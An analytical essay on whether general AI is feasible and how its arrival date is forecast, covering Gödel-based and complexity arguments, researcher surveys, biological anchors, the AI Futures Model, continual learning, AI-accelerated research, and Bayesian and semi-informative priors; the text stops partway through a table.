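Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that minds are not machines. A computer follows fixed rules, so there is some statement of the kind Gödel constructed that it cannot prove. A mathematician who understands Gödel's method can see that the statement is true. Because the mathematician could do this for any computer, Lucas concluded that no computer can equal the mind.

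But the mathematician can know the statement is true only by knowing that the computer's rules are consistent, and nobody could check this for a program complex enough to rival a human mind. The mathematician could show only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, which the computer can also prove. Human reasoning is probably inconsistent anyway, since mathematicians make mistakes. Even if Lucas were right about this ability, a machine could lack it and still match people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

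Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must rely on physical processes that no computer can simulate, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that these are quantum effects in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that these quantum states would last about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds at most, whereas neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Even if Penrose is right, general AI may still be possible. He allowed that people might build an intelligent device that used the same physics, although it would not be a computer in the ordinary sense.

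### Know-how and complex systems

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued against programs that followed explicit rules, the dominant kind of AI at the time. He argued that people usually see what matters in a situation without consulting any rules, because they have bodies and have grown up among other people. If a programmer tries to write this knowledge down as rules, the program needs more rules for when to apply those rules, and so on without end.

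Dreyfus's criticism of those programs has held up well, since their developers never managed to write down common sense. It is weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples. Dreyfus recognised this, but doubted that networks would generalise as people do without similar bodies and needs. That may be a good reason to doubt that text alone is enough, but it would not rule out a machine that had a body and learned by using it.

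In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can adequately model the mind, because it is a complex system that keeps changing with its surroundings and never settles into a stable pattern. Their claim would apply to neural networks too, since they argue that any AI program is a mathematical model and so cannot match such a system.

A machine could match what the mind can do without modeling it, even if the mind is too complex to predict. Weather is also a complex system, and nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but a computer can still generate a year of realistic weather. Similarly, a general AI would not have to predict what a particular person would say, only say something at least as useful. Developers built language models by adjusting a very flexible function until its output resembled the examples it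 was given, without having equations for human conversation.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the world will keep producing situations unlike the training examples, and that the resemblance will break down in them. They may be right, but how well a trained system copes with new situations has to be tested by experiment, and weak results so far would not show that general AI is mathematically impossible.

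### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn from data?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, concede that it is useful to think of human cognition as computation, so their argument does not depend on thinking machines being impossible in principle. They claim to prove that making a system with human-like cognition by training it on data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows out of control as the problem gets bigger. For example, a method that needs 2<sup>n</sup> steps for a problem of size n takes about a thousand steps when n is 10. When n is 100, a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

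In their set-up, an engineer can sample as many examples as desired of situations paired with human behaviour. The task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses suitable behaviour slightly more often than a random guesser. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, gives the condition as

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

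Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B<sub>s</sub> is the set of behaviours that suit the situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, a random guesser succeeds 1% of the time. The program has to beat that by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as the size n of the situation grows, though not too quickly. The engineer may even fail on most attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low because they aim to show that reaching the human level must be at least as hard as meeting it.

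The proof relies on another problem that computer scientists know to be intractable. Someone is given samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels and must tell whether a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. According to the argument, a method that could learn human-like behaviour could also search these samples for a program that beats chance. It would then solve the intractable problem, so no practical method of that kind can exist.

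Guerzhoy objects that the samples in the two problems differ. Samples in the intractable problem can follow any pattern, whereas human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on arbitrary patterns, so it would not solve the intractable problem. If the proof is instead about a method that can learn any pattern, it shows only that some patterns are unlearnable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

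Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would apply to recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012, probably in part because their inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others, suited the structure of photographs. As far as Guerzhoy knows, no one has proved that it is impossible to find biases that suit general intelligence, though perhaps nobody will find them. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, van Rooij and colleagues presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", which does not rule out assumptions that would make the problem easier.

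One way to repair the proof would be to show that some part of human behaviour is unlearnable. For example, people can carry out complicated procedures, and it may be impossible to infer a procedure from its results alone. But Guerzhoy notes that people usually do such work with pen and paper, and that learning could be easier if the data include the intermediate steps. It is also unclear whether people can carry out arbitrary procedures or only familiar ones. A repaired proof would also need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown general AI to be intractable, not that it is tractable.

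Another reason for doubt is that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce human brains. It did produce them by trial and error in a finite time, so some search process can succeed. But if that success depended on such luck, it is little evidence that engineers could repeat it.

Even if the proof is sound, general AI would remain possible in principle, because someone might design such a system without learning it from behaviour, or find it by luck. Van Rooij's practical conclusion is that AI systems made in the near future are "at best decoys" for human cognition. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) goes further, using a related result to argue against the view that minds are mechanisms. Patricia Rich and colleagues, including van Rooij, argue in that work that even perfect data on behaviour would not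 make it easy to infer the processes behind it. But mechanisms can also be hard to infer. A good cipher machine, for example, is a mechanism whose messages reveal almost nothing about its settings.

### Doubts about the goal and doubts about the route

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey accompanied the work of a panel of 24 experienced researchers, as The Decoder reported in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The panel found that existing systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked human-like memory of past events.

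Like LeCun's, these doubts concern the present route, not whether general AI is feasible. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell objects that current approaches all train "large feedforward circuits", networks in which signals pass only from input to output. The survey's respondents answered before the systems of 2026 existed.

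A more recent poll asked about both the goal and the route. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, gives these results:

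| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AGI cannot be built | 3.9% |
| AGI already exists | 22.3% |
| AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| Current methods are sufficient | 19.4% |
| Current methods might be sufficient | 26.2% |

Only about four people in this group said that AGI could not be built, while 54 said that it needed a breakthrough beyond current methods.

The poll is too small to give precise figures for the whole field. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share who think AGI impossible could easily be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and the share who think it needs a breakthrough from 43% to 62%. Those who chose to answer may also differ from those who did not. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. About 23 people said that AGI already exists, which implies that current methods are sufficient, but only 20 said that they are.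 The larger AAAI survey used a different question, so the gap between its 76% and the poll's 52.4% does not show that researchers have become more optimistic.

### What do the systems of 2026 add?

Capable AI systems are evidence of feasibility, much as octopuses and crows are. Each new ability shows that this particular ability was not the barrier to general AI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal and how the environment behaves. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, scored Astra at 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

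These scores make it harder to argue that a trained system can never work out what matters in a new situation. But success in the test environments might not carry over to everything people do, just as success at chess did not. Van Rooij could still call such a system a decoy if it proved unreliable elsewhere. The difference between the two scores suggests that Astra's performance depends heavily on whether it can keep its earlier reasoning.

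After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition. If AGI has arrived by some definition, then general AI is certainly feasible by that definition. By stricter definitions, important abilities are still missing. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis said in April 2026 that AI systems still needed to learn continuously, remember more reliably and reason more consistently. The AAAI panel had also named continuous learning and memory as gaps a year earlier. Hassabis still expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, so he evidently thinks these gaps can be closed.

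## How is difficulty estimated, and how does it become a date?

Even a forecaster who is sure that people can build general AI must estimate both its difficulty, meaning how much work remains, and how fast people will do that work, now and later, to predict when it will arrive. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a tunnel has ten kilometres to go cannot say when it will open without knowing how fast the crew digs and whether more crews will join.

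### Work, speed and time

Suppose that general AI needs D more units of work, that people now do r units a year, and that their effort grows continuously at rate g. After t years they are doing r × e<sup>gt</sup> units a year. By year T they have done (r/g)(e<sup>gT</sup> − 1) units in total, and they finish when that total equals D. Solving for T gives

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gD/r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. To take invented numbers, let r be 1 and D be 100, so that the project would take a century at today's pace. If g is 0.25, effort grows by about 28% a year and doubles every 2.8 years. The project then takes 13.0 years.

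| Work needed (D) | Constant effort | Effort keeps growing | Growth stops after year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 years | 13.0 years | 14.5 years |
| 200 | 200 years | 15.7 years | 22.7 years |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 22.1 years | 88.4 years |

If effort keeps growing, doubling the work adds only 2.7 years, because people do as much in those years as they did in the first 13. With this growth, doubling a project of any size adds no more than the time it takes effort to double. If growth stops after year 10, people have done about 45 units of work by then and continue at about 12 units a year, so doubling the work adds 8.2 years. If effort is constant from the start, doubling the work adds 100 years.

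Someone who discovers that general AI is twice as hard as they thought has a reason to expect it later. The delay could be anything from barely noticeable to a century, depending on what they believe about future effort, which they may not have studied.

Mistakes about growth can matter more than mistakes about difficulty. Halving g in the first example, while keeping the work at 100 units, gives 20.8 years, a delay of 7.8 years. This is almost three times the delay from doubling the work.

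Doubling the number of researchers may not double progress, since some will duplicate each other's work and others will have to wait for a training run to finish. The formula doesn't account for this, so a forecaster who uses it should count useful progress rather than salaries or hours.

### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to estimate this difficulty is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) system. Nobody had trained such a system, so she used comparisons from biology, which she called anchors.

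| Anchor | How it gives a computing requirement |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain performs while a child grows up, about 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
| Neural network (three versions) | The computation needed to train a network about as powerful as the brain, judging by how training needs grow with size in existing networks |
| Genome | The computation needed to train a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes |
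| Evolution | The computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10<sup>41</sup> operations |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that a brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Growing up takes roughly a billion seconds, so the total is 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The three neural network versions differ in how long a system must act before it gets feedback on its performance, from seconds to years. The longer the wait, the more computation each training example takes. The evolution anchor uses evolutionary history to estimate how much computation is needed, whereas Chalmers and Moravec used it to argue that general AI is possible.

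Cotra gave most of the weight to the neural network versions and combined all the anchors into one probability distribution. She then asked when some project could afford the computation. In simplified form, that happens in the first year t when

R / A(t) ≤ S(t) × C(t)

R is the number of operations needed with 2020 algorithms, and A(t) is the factor by which better algorithms have since reduced it. S(t) is the most anyone will spend on a training run, and C(t) is the number of operations a dollar buys. The median was around 2050.

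The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>. If affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grew tenfold every three years, it would cover that gap in 51 years. With tenfold growth every year, it would do so in 17. As in the effort formula, exponential growth turns huge uncertainty about difficulty into moderate uncertainty about dates, provided the growth lasts.

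Later critics concentrated on A(t). On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that Cotra set algorithmic progress far too low but got almost everything else more or less right. She had only one study to rely on, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to reach a given standard of image recognition halved about every 16 months. She slowed this to a halving every two to three years.

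Shah and colleagues cite an estimated halving time of about eight months for language models. Over ten years, a halving time of two and a half years reduces the requirement 16-fold, one of 16 months about 180-fold, and one of eight months about 33,000-fold. Alexander thinks the forecast would have been far too late even if Cotra had rounded the study's figure up.

One of Alexander's readers suspects that social pressure influenced Cotra's forecast. The reader suggests that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable answer in the 2050s. She later listed about five changes that shortened her forecast, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, and the reader takes this as evidence that she had room to get an earlier date in 2020. Alexander replies that she had little freedom over the input that mattered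 most. The reader admits that the suspicion is hard to disprove, and it would apply to almost any model with several uncertain inputs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the whole approach and called it "the trick that never works". He argued that engineers do not use computation the way brains or evolution do, so the amount biology used is a poor guide to the amount a machine needs. Cotra's median date of 2050 is still in the future, so it has not yet been proved wrong. Her critics can show that one input was badly wrong, but their view that the resulting date is too late is also a forecast.

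### The AI Futures Model

A more recent approach estimates the requirement from the performance of existing AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, takes this approach in its AI Futures Model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the August 2026 version. The model's first milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

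The model measures difficulty as the effective compute needed to create an automated coder. It projects how effective compute will grow as companies buy chips, hire researchers and use AI in their research, and the forecast date is when the projection reaches the amount needed. Later stages simulate the automation of research taste (judging which experiments are worth running) and the faster progress that might follow. An automated coder need not be a general AI, so the model gives an earlier date for it than for a system that matches top experts at nearly everything.

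The model's requirement was originally based on time horizons, as measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Lifland and colleagues see two "huge weaknesses" in this method. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the one before.

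Suppose the next doubling of the horizon takes five months and an automated coder is ten doublings away. If every doubling takes five months, the wait is 50 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the wait is 33 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is 80. If the doublings kept getting 10% shorter, the horizon would pass every finite length before month 50. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model as extremely sensitive to the assumption about how doubling times change, which could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. The paper proposes a model with 8 parameters instead of 33.

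The time horizon also depends on which tasks the testers choose. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's task set, the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. If time horizons double every 170 days, a factor of 20 amounts to about two years of progress.

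Lifland and colleagues now prefer coding speed-up, the factor by which AI makes software engineers at AI companies faster. A factor of 1 means AI gives no help, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are that the speed-up is now 2, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The remainder must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

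The present speed-up is very uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range METR found in a study of developers, as roughly the lowest plausible value. METR thought its range was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the average estimate was 4.

As with the effort formula, the growth rate matters more than the starting point or the target. If the present speed-up were only 1.04, the date would move to spring 2030. If an automated coder required a speed-up of 40 instead of 20, the date would be only five months later. But if the remainder doubled every ten months instead of every five, the date would move to early 2030, even with a present speed-up of 2.

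The group also uses revenue to estimate difficulty. It compares the leading AI developer's annual revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI systems, and finds that revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise. It then guesses how much revenue the leader would have when an automated coder arrives and uses this relationship to estimate the ECI score required. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's site trusts this method least of the three, because much of the revenue comes from trial projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. Another points out that competition could hold revenue down however capable the systems became.

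The three forecasters each weighted these methods and then adjusted the result by judgement. Their medians for the automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. These dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies.

The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that fit what they already believed.

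### When a discovery is missing

Extrapolating a trend works only if continuing it is enough to reach general AI. The hard part may instead be a discovery that nobody has made. Patel (June 2025) argued that language models lack continual learning, so they do not improve with practice as an employee does. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use them for his podcast, and the experience made him expect general AI later.

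Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching a child the saxophone. A child tries to play, hears the result and adjusts. No pupil would learn to play if the teacher sent each one away after the first mistake and gave the next one written notes on what went wrong, but according to Patel, this is how people have to teach language models. A model can pick up a user's preferences during a session, but loses them when the session ends.

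Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why this is hard to fix. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. Training it on something new changes those same weights and can erase older knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In the brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes more gradually.

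Patel estimated how long a solution might take by looking at how long earlier ideas took. Training models on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers seems simple in hindsight, but two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. He thought that if progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

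Patel was sure someone would solve the problem. He was pessimistic about the next few years but "especially bullish" about the next few decades, because copies of a system that learned on the job could pool what they learned, so one copy might in effect learn every job in the economy.

Researchers disagree about whether AI needs this discovery. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Patel that AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and at learning from few examples, but that both abilities are matters of degree and are improving. Patel's later piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes a similar bet by the leading laboratories. If a model could keep six months of work in its context, the material it can consult while answering, it might not need to change its weights.

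Patel doubts that this will work everywhere. Developers can run a thousand copies of a coding exercise at once, but they cannot send a thousand AI agents through the same checkout on Amazon without being blocked. They can build imitation websites for the agents to practise on, but that takes a lot of labour. This difficulty in providing practice might explain why AI has improved more slowly at using a computer than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through.

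The experts' dates vary accordingly. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that continual learning might be easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

### Limits on computing growth

Patel also expects the hazard rate to fall sharply after 2030, writing that "the yearly probability of AGI craters." The computing power used to train the leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he argues that limits on chips, electricity and money will stop this growth from continuing beyond the 2020s. Progress would then have to come mainly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easiest improvements.

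Such growth has to slow. If a training run cost $1 billion and the cost tripled every year, it would reach $243 billion after five years and $59 trillion after ten, about half of the world's annual economic output. Cheaper chips could only delay the slowdown.

A falling hazard rate makes the timeline more sensitive to difficulty. Suppose that general AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next five years and a 3% chance in each year after that. The median arrival time is 10.5 years away. If the problem is somewhat harder and the chance in each of the first five years is only 8%, the median moves to 14 years. If the early rates had lasted, the same change would have moved the median only from 6.6 years to 8.3.

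Patel's argument also explains why a forecast can combine an early median with a very late tail. If general AI does not arrive during the boom, yearly progress may be much smaller afterwards. Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributes the spread of later dates partly to computing power and human labour growing more slowly further into the future.

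Growth could also slow early if investors lose confidence. When a reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested there could be another AI winter, Alexander guessed that a crash would delay progress by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy its rivals' data centres and carry on. Another reader objected that nobody would finance new chip factories after a crash, so the supply of computing power would stop accelerating. In the effort formula, this would be like ending growth before year 10.

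### AI that speeds up AI research

But if AI systems can do some of the research needed to improve AI, effort can keep growing even when companies cannot hire people or buy chips any faster. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress, used this argument in reply to Patel. He gave continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did, mainly because he expected automated coders to speed up the search for it.

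The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave outside researchers access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes the central result, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the ECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

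According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but was very uncertain about that figure. Allowing for other sources of error, it thought the overall pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

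There are two reasons to doubt that AI research as a whole has doubled in speed. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Redwood Research found AI to be unusually strong at those. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But METR thinks the index could understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

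Zvi notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. Results from unreleased models count against that reading, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

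Workers' own estimates are much higher. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Even if they were right about particular tasks, the effect on their total output could be far smaller. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times faster, the researcher gets only about 1.8 times as much done, because the other half of the work takes as long as before.

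Measures of code have a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

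Epoch AI, a research organisation, studied 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It asked language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

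These findings are evidence that AI is helping, but people still direct the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that AI was speeding up the company's work but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He added that METR had found AI unable to make the most important contributions to training on its own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, which may make it harder to tell how much of a gap remains.

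A forecast depends heavily on whether AI gives research a single boost or one that keeps growing. In the first example above, 100 units of work took 13.0 years. If AI doubles the speed of research once and growth then continues at the old rate, the time falls to 10.4 years. If AI instead doubles the growth rate, the time falls to 7.9 years, and it falls further if the growth rate keeps rising.

Whether the boost keeps growing depends partly on how quickly the remaining research gets harder. Suppose each new generation of AI makes research 30% faster, but the next generation takes 20% more work. The gap between generations then shrinks by about 8% each time. If research instead gets 20% faster and the work grows by 30%, the gap lengthens by about 8% each time, even though AI is still speeding up research.

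The arrival date also depends on whether AI speeds up research before growth in computing power slows. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that AI would be able to do month-long tasks reliably in about four years, and that research might then speed up substantially. It projected that growth in computing power would start slowing at around the same time. Faster research could make up for the slowdown if it comes first, but if it comes a few years late, researchers would have to finish developing general AI with less help from new computing power.

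METR's findings make it more likely that automation will come first, and Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* recounts that the AI Futures forecasters moved their dates forward in response. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But METR had little confidence in this, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

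## Can learning more raise confidence and lengthen the timeline at once?

Learning more can do both, and Bayes' rule shows which evidence would have that effect. The forecaster in the earlier illustration became more confident and lengthened the timeline at once, but the illustration didn't explain why. Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

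### Evidence of feasibility and evidence of difficulty

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster at the start of AI research sees a 40% chance that general AI is easy, with a hazard rate of about 1 in 20 a year, and a 40% chance that it is hard, with a hazard rate of about 1 in 200 a year. The forecaster also sees a 20% chance that nobody can ever build it. If the rates stay constant, the chance of going t years without success is e<sup>−t/20</sup> in the easy case and e<sup>−t/200</sup> in the hard one.

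Seventy years then pass without success, which is about how long AI research has been going. The chance of this was 3% if general AI is easy, 70% if it is hard and 100% if it is infeasible. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these chances gives 1.2%, 28.2% and 20%, which rescale to about 2%, 57% and 40%.

Next, the forecaster sees evidence that is ten times as likely if general AI is feasible, whether easy or hard, as it would be if general AI were infeasible. For example, a machine might do something that sceptics had argued no machine could do.

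| | At the start | After 70 years without success | After the new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 2% | 4% |
| Hard | 40% | 57% | 90% |
| Never | 20% | 40% | 6% |
| Confidence in feasibility | 80% | 60% | 94% |
| Conditional median wait | 36 years | 130 years | 130 years |
| Unconditional median wait | 67 years | 358 years | 144 years |
| Chance of arrival within the next 50 years | 46% | 15% | 23% |

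Over the whole period, confidence has risen from 80% to 94%, while the conditional median wait, measured from the time of each forecast, has risen from about 36 years to about 130. The years of failure caused all of the lengthening and, on their own, lowered confidence. The new evidence then raised confidence but did not change the conditional median, because that evidence was equally likely whether general AI is easy or hard.

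The time to the unconditional median also more than doubles, because confidence was already high and could rise only slightly.

A single finding can have both effects. Confidence rises if the finding is more likely when general AI is feasible than when it is not, and the conditional timeline lengthens if the finding is more likely when general AI is hard than when it is easy. A prototype that works, but only after far more effort than planned, might meet both conditions. Suppose that, at the start, such a result is four times as likely if general AI is hard as it is if general AI is easy or infeasible. The result would then raise confidence from 80% to 91% and the conditional median from 36 years to about 95.

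In practice, evidence of feasibility is usually also evidence about difficulty, because an impressive demonstration is usually more likely if the remaining work is easy. In the example, seventy years of failure favour "hard" over "easy" by 23 to 1. To bring the conditional median back to 36 years, a demonstration would have to favour "easy" by the same factor. Much of the disagreement about the AI systems of 2026 is about whether they favour "easy" that strongly.

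### Why belief in difficulty supports belief in feasibility

Past failure links the question of whether general AI is feasible to the question of how hard it is. Suppose two people both start out 80% sure that it is feasible, but one is certain that, if feasible, it is easy, and the other is certain that it is hard. After seventy years without success, the first should put feasibility at 11% and the second at 74%.

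Both started with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of feasibility. The one who thinks the problem is easy has to multiply the 4 by 0.03, the chance that an easy problem would have gone unsolved this long, while the one who thinks it is hard multiplies it by 0.70. If general AI is hard, seventy years of failure are not very surprising and are only weak evidence about whether it can be built.

This explains why someone can argue that general AI is very difficult without doubting that it is feasible. It also means that anyone who thinks general AI is both easy and feasible has to explain why nobody has built it yet. A common explanation is that early researchers lacked the computing power to make a serious attempt. If serious attempts were made only in the last twenty of the seventy years, someone who thinks the problem is easy can still put the probability that it is feasible at 60%.

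Some setbacks lower confidence that general AI is feasible. Suppose that the forecaster in the table, after seventy years, learns for certain that general AI is not easy. Confidence in feasibility falls slightly, from 59.5% to 58.5%, because this rules out one of the ways general AI could have been feasible. A discovery about difficulty raises confidence only if the discovery is more likely when general AI is feasible than when it is not.

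### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The example used assumed values for the two hazard rates. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to estimate the rate from years of failed effort. He defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation when the field began in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived. He then asks what that person should believe about when it will arrive.

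Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession. If each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance is equally likely at first, then after n failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). By 2020 there had been 64 years without success, so the rule gave AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the next year and about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036.

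But Laplace's rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore replaces its starting assumption. In his version, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year. Davidson calls v the number of virtual successes. The larger v is, the more strongly the forecaster holds the initial estimate, and the less each failure lowers the estimated chance of success. He mostly sets v to 1, which makes success 50% likely within the first N − 1 years.

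He chooses the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with other projects. These include 11 major advances in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years, and notable mathematical conjectures, each with about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. He considers all his comparisons weak, but settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. After 64 failures, the central figure falls only to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a plain explanation of the method, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability.

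Besides treating each year as a trial, Davidson also counts each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial, or each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Both were growing fast, so there would be many trials before 2036, and the central estimates rise to 8% for research effort and 15% for computing power. Combining the methods, he puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

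To allow for impossibility, Davidson gives it some probability in 1956 and increases that probability with each year of failure. The effect depends on the first-trial probability, as these results for a starting weight of 20% show:

| First-trial probability | Chance in 2020 that AGI is impossible | AGI by 2036, if certainly possible | AGI by 2036, allowing for impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
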